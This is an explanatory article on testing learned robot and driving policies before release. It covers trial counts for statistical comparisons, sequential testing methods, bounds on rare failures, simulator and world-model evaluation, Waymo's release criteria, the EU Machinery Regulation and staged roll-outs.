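In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at Toyota Research Institute studied large behaviour models, which are policies trained on demonstrations of many different tasks. They trained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it for a particular task, and compared it with a policy of the same design trained only on that task. The study included 1,800 rollouts on two-armed physical robots, with 50 for each combination of model, task and conditions.

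Staff matched the starting arrangements by laying a picture of the required scene over the live camera image and moving the objects until the two lined up. This worked well for objects close to the table surface but poorly for tall ones. They ran every model from one arrangement, in random order, before setting up the next, and the evaluator didn't know which model was running.

Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each rollout, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Each rollout's progress score was the share of milestones the robot reached, which distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. When a second group rechecked about a quarter of the rollouts, they disagreed with 2.3% of the success judgments and 6.3% of the answers to individual questions. Errors of this size could hide a small improvement.

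The study also shows why success criteria need a time limit. Staff let each physical rollout continue until the robot succeeded, did something dangerous or stopped making progress, while the simulator stopped every rollout at a fixed time. Robots turned a mug upright more often in the physical trials than in simulation. But when the team applied the simulator's time limit to the physical rollouts, the success rate fell close to the low rate in simulation.

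The fine-tuned model was significantly better than the single-task policy on two of three physical tasks from the model's original training data, and the team could not tell which was better on the third. On five harder tasks that were new to the model, including coring and slicing an apple, it succeeded significantly more often than the single-task policy on two and made more progress on four. The single-task policy never finished one of the five, setting a breakfast table. A large behaviour model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations still got further than the single-task policy trained on all of them.

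The fine-tuned model's advantage was clearer when conditions changed. In simulation, it was significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, and on 10 of 16 after the team changed details such as lighting, textures and camera positions.

After the trials, the team found a bug that had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller check in simulation. Correcting the bug made little difference under ordinary conditions but improved performance under changed ones.

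Barreiros and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics don't account for chance differences between training runs. This matters more to someone claiming that one training method beats another than to an operator, who only needs to know about the model it plans to release. But if engineers retrain that model after the test, even on the same data, they have a different model and need to test again.

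### How many trials a comparison needs

A model that succeeds in 25 of 50 trials could have a true success rate from about 36% to 64%. Barreiros and colleagues note on the study's project page that confidence intervals from 50 trials are generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

To plan a comparison, engineers choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that if the models are equally good, the test will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the difference is as large as expected, the test will detect it 80% of the time. A standard formula for the number of independent trials per model is

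n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the top of the fraction is about 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, so each model needs 356 trials.

| Old model | New model | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 32 |
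| 60% | 80% | 82 |
| 60% | 70% | 356 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,471 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 4,673 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. At three minutes for each run and reset, 356 trials of each model would occupy one arm for about 36 hours. With only 50 trials each, the test would detect an improvement in success rate from 60% to 70% only 18% of the time, and the better model would score no higher than the worse one about one time in six.

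Testing both models from the same starting arrangements can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose both models succeed from 50% of the arrangements, both fail from 20%, only the new model succeeds from another 20%, and only the old one succeeds from the last 10%. The success rates are still 70% for the new model and 60% for the old one, but a test that compares the results pair by pair needs about 234 pairs instead of 356.

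Differences between models are also easier to see on harder tasks, so Barreiros and colleagues aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where they are easiest to see. An operator whose arm succeeds 99% of the time could test on awkward parcels, but it would also need trials with the usual mix to estimate how the model will do in service.

Before a release, the operator often needs to know that the new model isn't worse than the current one. Finding no significant difference in a test isn't enough, because with 50 trials that result is likely even when one model is clearly worse. The operator has to choose the largest drop in success rate it would accept and run enough trials to rule out a bigger one. If both models have a true success rate of 90%, ruling out a drop of 5 percentage points takes about 450 trials per model, and ruling out a drop of 1 point takes about 11,000.

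### Stopping early

If engineers apply an ordinary 5% test after every batch of trials so that they can stop at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced checks, the overall false-positive rate rises to about 14%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes STEP, a method that allows a check after every pair of trials. The engineer sets the maximum number of pairs and the total false-positive rate in advance. STEP divides that rate evenly among the checks, so with 100 pairs and a 5% limit, each check can add at most 0.05 percentage points.

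Before the trials begin, a program works through every possible pair of success counts at every stage. It marks the counts at which the test can stop without exceeding the false-positive risk allowed up to that stage. During the trials, the engineer looks up the current counts, then either declares one model better or runs another pair of trials. If the test reaches the maximum number of trials without a decision, the result is "undecided".

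| Comparison on physical robots | Success rates | Pairs before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 19 of 50 |
| Cleaning a spill, with new or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 of 50 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more or less clutter | 59% and 68% | Undecided after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different VLAs | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

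Snyder and colleagues estimate that the two undecided comparisons would have needed about 500 trials on each side. When the difference is large, allowing for a long test adds few trials. Raising the maximum from 50 pairs to 500 delayed the towel decision only from 19 pairs to 23. On three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 pairs out of a possible 1,500, while two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578.

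STEP accepts only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to progress scores with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

X(new) = X(old) × [ 1 + ξ × (new model's score − old model's score) ]

The scores and the weight ξ all lie between 0 and 1. The program sets ξ before each pair, using only earlier results. If ξ is 0.5 and the new model completes 80% of the task while the old one completes 40%, X grows by a factor of 1.2. If every pair gave this result, X would pass 20 after 17 pairs.

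With a 5% false-positive limit, the engineer stops the test and concludes that the new model is better when X reaches 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on the new model in every pair. If the new model is no better than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The 5% limit therefore holds however often the engineer checks X.

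Snyder and colleagues applied both methods to finished trials from the Toyota study. The original comparison used 500 rollouts on the study's five hard physical tasks. STEP would have needed 376 and N-SCORE 286. An older general-purpose method would have needed only 260 with the same progress scores, so most of the saving probably came from using the scores rather than from N-SCORE.

A progress score measures how far a robot gets through a task, which is slightly different from how often it finishes. On the apple-slicing task, N-SCORE showed after 29 pairs that the large behaviour model got further, while STEP had reached no conclusion after 50. This doesn't show that the model finishes more often, which matters to an operator because a parcel that stops just short of the scanner still goes unread.

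Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the improvement, because a test is more likely to stop during a lucky run. A test that ends after 19 pairs is also unlikely to reveal an uncommon failure. It seems best to use early stopping to reject weak candidates quickly, and to run a full set of trials on the model the operator intends to release.

### Rare failures and serious harms

A run of successes puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

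p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that runs 50,000 rollouts a day would have about 500 failures a day. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
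| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 |

A failure rate limit of 1% may be enough for dropped parcels, but if an arm struck a worker in even 1 in 100,000 trials, the fleet would have one such accident every two days. Ruling out that rate takes about 300,000 trials without an accident. At three minutes per trial, one arm would have to run day and night for more than 20 months, and the operator would probably have replaced the model by then.

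Comparing two models on rare failures takes even more trials. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.2%, with the same error rates as before, takes about 23,500 trials per model. If the old model fails twice in 300 trials and the new one doesn't fail at all, the operator has learned almost nothing about which is safer.

Engineers can get more information by staging the hazard. The rate of harm is

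(how often the hazard occurs) × (chance of harm when it does)

For example, testers might push a foam hand into the arm's path 300 times. If the arm stops every time, the chance that it fails to stop is at most about 1%. If a real hand enters the path once in 10,000 rollouts, harm would then occur in at most about 1 in 1,000,000 rollouts. Establishing the same limit without staging the hazard would take 3 million rollouts.

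This calculation assumes that the estimate of how often hands enter the path is good and that real hands behave like the foam one. Even if both assumptions hold, the limit allows one injury every 20 days across the fleet. The true rate could be far lower, but the trials can't show that.

For serious harms, the case for release therefore has to rest partly on safeguards as well as trials of the policy. Engineers can limit the arm's speed and force so that a collision does little damage, or use a verified controller with its own distance sensor. Trials are still useful for checking that these protections work as designed. But engineers can't stage hazards they haven't thought of, so the operator also has to track incidents after release.

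### Regressions hidden by the average

A model can improve on average and still become much worse at an important task. Suppose 90% of parcels are boxes and 10% are soft bags, and the old model handles 90% of each correctly. The new model handles 94% of the boxes but only 70% of the bags. Its overall success rate rises from 90% to 91.6%, but its failure rate on bags triples, from 10% to 30%.

In the Toyota study, the fine-tuned model did better on average than the single-task policies across all 16 familiar simulated tasks. But when it had to turn a cup upside down under ordinary conditions, it succeeded in only 33.5% of rollouts, substantially less than the single-task policy. In 89 of the 200 rollouts, the robot stayed in its starting position until time ran out. An operator that looked only at the average would have released a robot that often froze on this task. The freezing disappeared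 when the team changed the conditions, so testing only under difficult conditions would also have missed it.

In the parcel example, detecting a fall from 90% to 70% on bags takes 62 bag trials per model. With the usual mix of parcels, engineers would need about 620 trials to get that many. They can save time by testing a fixed number of bags and boxes separately, then weighting the results by how common each is to get the overall rate. They can use the same approach for lighting, sites and fragile contents, and run more trials in the conditions where a failure would do the most harm.

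Testing many conditions makes false findings more likely. If a new model is exactly as good as the old one under 20 conditions and engineers test each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a significant difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each condition is tested at the 0.25% level. Snyder and colleagues used this correction with STEP, testing three tasks at 1% each for an overall limit of 3%.

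Barreiros and colleagues corrected for the number of models they compared on each task, but not for the number of tasks, so one odd result among 16 could be chance. The cup result probably isn't, because the robot froze in nearly half its rollouts, which is an obvious fault. On a plate-stacking task, the fine-tuned model did worse than the single-task policy only under changed conditions. That result is less certain because the team found no systematic cause for it.

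A strict threshold also makes real regressions harder to find. With 62 bag trials per model, lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.25% cuts the chance of detecting the drop on bags from 80% to about 40%. Before a release, a missed regression usually does more harm than a false alarm. Engineers can use the 5% level to flag suspicious conditions, then run new trials on only those. They shouldn't reuse the first results, because chance often makes the flagged conditions look worse than they are.

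### Correlated trials and shared testing

Repeating the same starting arrangement makes trials less independent, just as running the same model on many robots does. In the towel-folding trials, for instance, each model ran ten times from each of five arrangements.

The correction for correlated robots also works here, applied to each group of repeats. If engineers run 300 trials as 30 repeats of 10 arrangements, and outcomes from the same arrangement have a correlation of 0.2, the trials are worth about

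300 ÷ [ 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2 ] = 44 independent ones

If no trials fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is then nearly 7%, not 1%. Using 300 different arrangements on the same robot would avoid this. But if every trial takes place at one site, with the same lamps and one batch of bags, the results may still not apply elsewhere.

Laboratories can test policies in more varied conditions by sharing the work. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven universities that all use the same type of robot arm. A central server picks two policies at random and gives an evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

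Because the scenes differ from one comparison to the next, counting wins could be misleading. A policy might have a poor record because it drew difficult tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore estimate each policy's ability together with the difficulty of the tasks:

P(A beats B) = sum over task types t of ν(t) × σ(θ(A) + ψ(A,t) − τ(t)) × [ 1 − σ(θ(B) + ψ(B,t) − τ(t)) ]

Here θ is a policy's general ability, τ is the difficulty of a type of task, and ψ adjusts for a policy being unusually good or bad at that type. ν is the share of comparisons that belong to each type, and σ turns any number into a probability. The product is the chance that A succeeds where B fails. The program estimates all these quantities from the evaluators' choices, so nobody has to label the tasks.

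If two policies have abilities of 1 and 0 and no special strengths, the chance that the better one succeeds and the other fails is 37% on a task of average difficulty (τ = 0). That chance falls to about 2% on a very easy task (τ = −4), because both usually succeed, and to about 5% on a very hard one (τ = 4). Comparisons on very easy or very hard tasks therefore reveal little about which policy is better.

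The RoboArena network made 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the team also ran every policy on every task, 4,284 rollouts in total. With the same number of rollouts, RoboArena's ranking was closer to the ranking from this full set than one from conventional testing at a single site. When Snyder and colleagues reanalysed scores for four of the policies, N-SCORE distinguished all four using 1,419 trials. The older general-purpose method used 1,881 trials and couldn't distinguish two of them.

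The top-ranked policy may still not be good enough for an operator's own parcels, and university evaluators may choose tasks that are nothing like a warehouse's. But the operator can copy the design by running the old and new models back to back at several of its own sites. Each pair of runs uses the same lamps, belt and bags, so differences between the sites don't favour either model.

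## Replay, simulation and the decision to release

Physical trials are too slow to test everything about a new model, so operators do much of the testing on computers. They replay recordings, simulate scenes that react to the robot, or have a world model generate what happens next. Of these methods, replay stays closest to real events, and a world model can depart furthest from them.

### Replaying recordings

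In the simplest replay, the new model receives recorded sensor data, and a program compares the model's commands with the recorded ones. This takes few resources and is a good way to check whether the model still detects a pedestrian or computes its commands in time.

A close match between commands is a weaker sign of success. Suppose one model is 0.5 mm off at every step, while another is exact at 99 steps out of 100 but 5 mm off as the gripper closes on an envelope. Both have a mean squared error of 0.25 mm², but only the second is likely to miss the envelope.

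The comparison becomes less reliable once the new model would have acted differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 10 m/s with another car 8 m behind it, and the new model would have braked at 2 m/s². That would put it 1 m behind its recorded position after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. The car behind repeats its recorded motion, in which its driver had no reason to brake, so the replay shows a collision after about 2.8 seconds, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

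Replay can also hide a collision. If an oncoming driver slowed because the old model edged into a junction, the recorded driver still slows when the new model waits before pulling out. Once the new model takes a different path, the recorded camera images also no longer match the car's position.

Engineers can limit the error by ignoring the rest of the recording once the new model has moved the robot, say, half a metre from its recorded position. In the braking example, that leaves 0.7 seconds of usable recording. Replay is therefore most reliable when the new model behaves almost exactly like the old one and least needs testing.

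Waymo (2020) described replaying logs on a large scale. When a test driver took over, the company also simulated what the car would have done otherwise. This counterfactual simulation supplies some of the outcomes that are missing from the logs because the driver took over, but everything after the takeover comes from the simulator.

### Simulators that react

A reactive simulator replaces the recorded driver with a program that responds to the new model. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, 8 m apart, and the simulated driver behind takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the car in front. The gap closes by speed × reaction time, or 10 × 0.5 = 5 m, so the cars stop 3 m apart. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would need a gap of 15 m to stop safely, so the cars collide.

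Both reaction times are plausible, so the result depends on which one the engineers assumed. They should try a range of values and check whether their conclusion changes. For a parcel arm, the doubtful assumptions are more likely to be about the friction and stiffness of a soft bag.

Waymo checks some of its simulations against physical tests on a track. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that the company built most of its simulated emergencies from sensor data recorded on the track, which preserves realistic noise. As its sensor simulation improved, Waymo used more fully synthetic scenes, especially for events that are hard to stage.

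### Checking a simulator against physical robots

To check a simulator for robot arms, engineers run several policies both in simulation and on physical robots, then compare the success rates. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each policy, engineers find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all the policies, and a perfect score is 0.

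| Policy | Physical success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 55% |
| C | 75% | 50% |

In this invented example, the correlation is 0.93. The simulator ranks B and C in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 5 percentage points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.03. Both scores look good, yet an engineer who relied on the simulator would release the wrong model. The simulated rates are also 15 to 25 points too low, and a constant error of this kind affects neither measure.

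A new release usually differs only slightly from the old one, so the simulator has to distinguish between similar policies. It can achieve a high correlation with real results by separating very good policies from very bad ones, which is much easier. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can be unstable when the policies have similar physical success rates.

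*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) helped establish simulation as a check on robot policies by introducing SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes made to look as much like the physical ones as possible. The simulator ranked every policy correctly on all but one task. It also predicted physical performance much better than a form of replay that measures the policies' squared error on stored demonstrations. But people had to build each scene by hand, and physics simulators still model liquids and soft objects poorly.

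### World models as simulators

A world model can skip most of that construction because it learns from video how scenes change. The policy receives an image and chooses its commands, the world model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy using its video generator Veo (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*). The team trained Veo further on robot recordings so that it could generate four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of arm positions. Each simulated rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 physical trials.

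The team first used 80 combinations of scene and instruction that resembled the training data. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were too low, but they rose and fell with the rates in physical trials.

For unfamiliar conditions, the team edited the starting photograph to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. Staff then recreated the edited scenes with physical objects. For the strongest policy, Veo predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and the new object most. The physical results were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. This is encouraging, but with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would correlate at least this well about 7% of the time. Policies were harder to compare on new objects because they all had low success rates.

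Veo may be more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for measuring success rates. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team reproduced both mistakes with physical props. This kind of search doesn't need accurate success rates, since a physical test can confirm each mistake it finds. The policy may still be dangerous even if the search finds nothing.

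Some later studies report even closer agreement. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model's estimates for six policies, each with 90 sessions, had a correlation of 0.983 with the physical results. But the world model received the starting image and the policy's whole sequence of commands, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. An operator can't get such a sequence for a new policy without first running it somewhere. *PlayWorld* (2026) did let policies react to the generated images, and the correlation was 0.88.

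Errors in the success rate can go either way. Veo's estimates were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, although that comparison had only five physical rollouts for each policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) shows one reason for optimism. Its baseline model sometimes invented a successful ending after a failed grasp, and its estimates roughly followed

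predicted success = 0.087 + 0.919 × true success

A policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The error is largest for the weakest policies, which an operator most needs to reject. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but the "true" rates used for comparison came from a conventional simulator. *ProWorld* (2026) adds failed interactions to the world model's training data to try to prevent invented successes.

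A world model's speed setting can change how it ranks policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies on 17 tasks. When the world models had only two passes to refine their images, some ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the physical result. Scoring the videos can add further errors. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o occasionally gave a top score to a video in which almost nothing had moved.

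*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models on eight tasks and found that following the robot's commands faithfully over a long rollout mattered more than producing realistic frames. Each full rollout joined 20 to 30 generated segments, so small errors could build up. If each segment had an independent 2% chance of a serious error, only about 60% of 25-segment rollouts would avoid one.

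### Failures in the wrong place

A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly but be wrong about how often each kind of failure happens. Suppose a policy drops the cloth in 25% of its rollouts and reaches for the wrong object in 5%. If the world model swaps these two figures, it still correctly predicts 70% success. Engineers would then work on the policy's choice of object when its grip was the main problem.

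*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for such mistakes. It sorted failures into planning errors, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. The models, including the one that best tracked overall success, were also poor at predicting the stage at which each policy tended to fail.

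The team then looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy's success rate fall sharply. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the world models underestimated the drop. If moving the basket cuts the real success rate from 90% to 40%, for example, a world model might predict a fall from 85% to 75%. This is a serious weakness in a release test, which has to find conditions where a small change causes many failures.

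The reference results for these sharp changes came from conventional simulators, so they don't directly measure the error on physical robots. On present evidence, operators can use world models to discard weak controllers and search for hazards, but a high simulated success rate isn't enough to justify releasing a controller.

### Past failures as a permanent test set

After engineers fix a fault, they can add the case that exposed it to a regression test set, which every later model has to pass. For the parcel arm, they might keep the torn envelope it dropped and present it to each new model in the same position. A car company can rebuild the scene in a simulator, because a recording alone becomes unreliable when the new model acts differently from the recorded one.

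Waymo's library of emergency scenarios draws on human crashes, its own test drives and experts' knowledge of what could go wrong. Kusano and colleagues say that the company keeps adding scenarios and that the library converges on a representative set. They don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the share of scenarios a car passes is not an estimate of its crash rate.

A perfect score shows that old faults haven't returned in the form in which engineers stored them. It says little about new ones, since the engineers chose and trained the model with those cases in mind. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much the set leaves out:

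chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ failures recorded

Suppose engineers sort 5,000 failures into kinds and find that 250 kinds have occurred only once. About 5% of future failures will then be of kinds they have never seen. In a fleet with 500 failures a day, that is about 25 a day that no test in the set covers. The estimate assumes that the model and its surroundings stay the same, but a retrained model can fail in ways the old one never did.

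### How Waymo decides

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. Its collision-avoidance tests cover emergencies that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo compares its software with NIEON, a computer model of a sober, alert driver who is watching the danger. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

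Waymo scores the results by group, such as conflicts with cyclists. A group of 200 scenarios could pass if the software does better than NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, in 30, worse in 12 and equally well in the rest. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating NIEON every time isn't practical, partly because they give NIEON the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right, while a human driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out.

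These tests are one of twelve criteria in Waymo's approval guidelines, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out:

| What the review examines | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Whether engineers have found and dealt with hazards | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management |
| How the software is likely to drive | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, rules of the road, vulnerable road users, high-severity situations |
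| Whether the company can respond to problems in service | Field safety |

The company sets targets before each review. The person responsible for each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior staff drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with limits on where and how far the cars drive.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, so it seems a release could miss one target and still be approved on balance. A single event can also block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened. Their approach leaves room for judgment about risks that can't be measured on one scale, but makes the decision harder for an outsider to check.

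Some of the criteria could miss failures that affect many cars at once. The "impeded progress" criterion, for example, compares the rate of improper stops with a target. A fleet could meet that target over millions of miles and still have hundreds of cars stop on one evening, as happened in San Francisco seven months after the guidelines appeared.

The guidelines contain no numerical targets, so outsiders have to rely on Waymo's own account of how demanding the tests are, how well each release scored, and how closely the simulations match real driving. The 84% figure for NIEON also comes from Waymo. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

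Regulators provide some outside checks. In November 2025, California's motor vehicle department approved the area and conditions in which Waymo's cars may operate, as shown in a Waymo filing to the state's utilities regulator. The approval limits the scope of the service but does not replace independent test results on each release. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) explains that UN and EU rules for automated cars also require the "absence of unreasonable risk", with human driving as the baseline.

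### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes it as a formal explanation of how a company reached that conclusion.

For the parcel arm, the main claim might be that it won't seriously injure someone who reaches onto the belt. One supporting claim is that the arm stops when a hand comes near, based on 300 trials with a foam hand. Another is that a collision at the permitted speed does little damage, based on force measurements. Seeing the claims beside their evidence can lead a reviewer to ask questions that a table of success rates would not prompt, such as whether the sensor also detects a gloved hand or whether the force limit still holds when the arm carries a heavy parcel.

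*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends that a company's argument cover overall risk and the risk in particular scenarios, including the risk from scenarios nobody has identified. The company must also show that the argument still holds after deployment. Waymo's predictions about a release are provisional because only service on the road can confirm them.

At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. This should catch some errors, but everyone involved works for the company. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how the company released a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but warns that the numbers in its examples may not be realistic.

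*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several driving companies, proposes checks that an operator of robot arms could also use. Before a release moves forward, staff would check whether the simulator is good enough to support the claim being made, whether old faults need retesting, and whether the tested system matches the one going into service.

### Robot arms, humanoids and the EU Machinery Regulation

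Developers of learned policies for robot arms and humanoids have mostly published success rates from their own trials. Those rates show what a policy can do, but not what score it needs for release, who approves the release, or what would block it. This makes it hard to tell whether the developers' internal reviews are as thorough as Waymo's.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will place additional requirements on industrial arms and many other robots. Road cars have separate approval rules.

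The regulation's strictest rules cover machine learning that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent body, not just the manufacturer, has to assess such a system. A learned detector that stops the parcel arm when it detects a hand could fall under these rules. A policy that only chooses how to grip parcels probably would not, if a separate, conventional system protects people. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety function out of the learned policy.

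The wording clearly covers a system that keeps learning after deployment, but it is less clear whether it covers a detector that engineers train, freeze and replace with each release.

The regulation also requires machines to log the safety software versions installed after sale and to keep each record for five years after installation. Retraining doesn't automatically make a robot a new machine in law. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires certain further protective measures.

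Whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected parts. Suppose a warehouse buys a robot arm and retrains it to move twice as fast, which the manufacturer had not planned for, and the arm now needs a new guard with changes to its safety controls. The warehouse would probably take on the manufacturer's duty to assess the modified arm. An update that the manufacturer planned and included in its original risk assessment would normally not count as a substantial modification, so manufacturers have good reason to decide before the first sale what later retraining may change.

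## Staged roll-out and monitoring after release

Engineers can test a new version only in conditions they think of. If they install it on every robot at once, any fault they missed reaches the whole fleet. A staged roll-out starts with a few robots and adds more as evidence builds up.

### Releasing in stages

For the parcel fleet, the procedure might be:

1. Pick 1% of the arms at random from several sites and install the new version on them.
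2. Compare them with the arms still on the old version, over the same days.
3. If the results meet criteria set in advance, widen the release to 5% of the fleet, then 25%, then all of it.
4. If they don't, stop widening or go back to the old version.

Robot arms are chosen at random to get the new version because a version that starts at the best-lit site will look better than it is. Arms on the two versions can also affect each other. If the new version requests help twice as often, arms on the old version also wait longer for a helper, so comparing the two groups understates the harm.

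The criteria for expanding a stage should require a minimum amount of work as well as a minimum number of days, because few failures in two weeks is weak evidence if the conveyor belts were stopped for half that time. An operator might expand the first stage after 3,500 runs of the new controller if its failure rate is no more than 0.3 percentage points above the old version's, nobody has been hurt, and engineers can explain every new kind of failure.

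In 2020, Waymo described a roll-out staged by level of human supervision. In a new place, people first drove the cars manually, then the cars drove themselves with trained operators ready to take over, and finally they drove without operators. After each software release, a field safety programme collected concerns from employees, riders, suppliers and the public.

Rolling back to the old version needs its own test. Each robot should keep the old version in storage, and engineers should practise switching back on idle robots. They also have to restore whatever changed along with the model, such as map formats and alarm thresholds.

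### What a small first stage can detect

The parcel fleet runs 50,000 rollouts a day, of which 1% fail. If a new version is first released to 1% of the fleet, those robots would have about 35 failures a week at the old failure rate. If the new version doubles that rate, engineers will see about 70, which is too large a jump to blame on chance. A rise from 1% to 1.1% adds only three or four failures a week at this stage, and will probably go unnoticed until the release reaches a quarter of the fleet, where it adds about 88 a week.

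Rare incidents are much harder to catch. Suppose a new version of a driverless car's software has a fault that would make cars pass stopped school buses illegally 1.5 times a week if the whole fleet ran it. On 1% of the fleet, the expected number is

1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015 a week, or one in about 67 weeks

If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−expected number). With two weeks at each stage, the chances are:

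| Share of fleet | Expected incidents in two weeks | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 100% | 3 | 95% |

The fault has a 39% chance of passing through all three partial stages without an incident and reaching the whole fleet undetected. Waiting longer at the first stage is a poor remedy, since even a year at 1% gives only a 54% chance of seeing the fault.

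The first stage is worthwhile because it limits the damage from severe faults. A fault that would cause 100 collisions a week across the whole fleet would cause about one a week if only 1% of the robots had the new controller. But a first stage with no faults is almost no evidence that rare faults are absent, so engineers still have to look for those on test tracks and in simulation.

### Counting incidents against exposure

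Collisions are too rare to be the only measure, so operators also count events that happen more often. They need to know the exposure for each count, which is the number of opportunities for the event to occur.

| Count | Exposure | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Rollouts that a person could interrupt | Helpers grow more or less cautious |
| Alarms | Rollouts under the same monitor and threshold | Recalibration changes the count |
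| Near misses | Close encounters, such as people crossing ahead | A different definition of "near" |
| Rule violations | Situations where the rule applies | Nobody notices some violations |
| Collisions | Miles, separated by type of road | Other drivers cause many of them |

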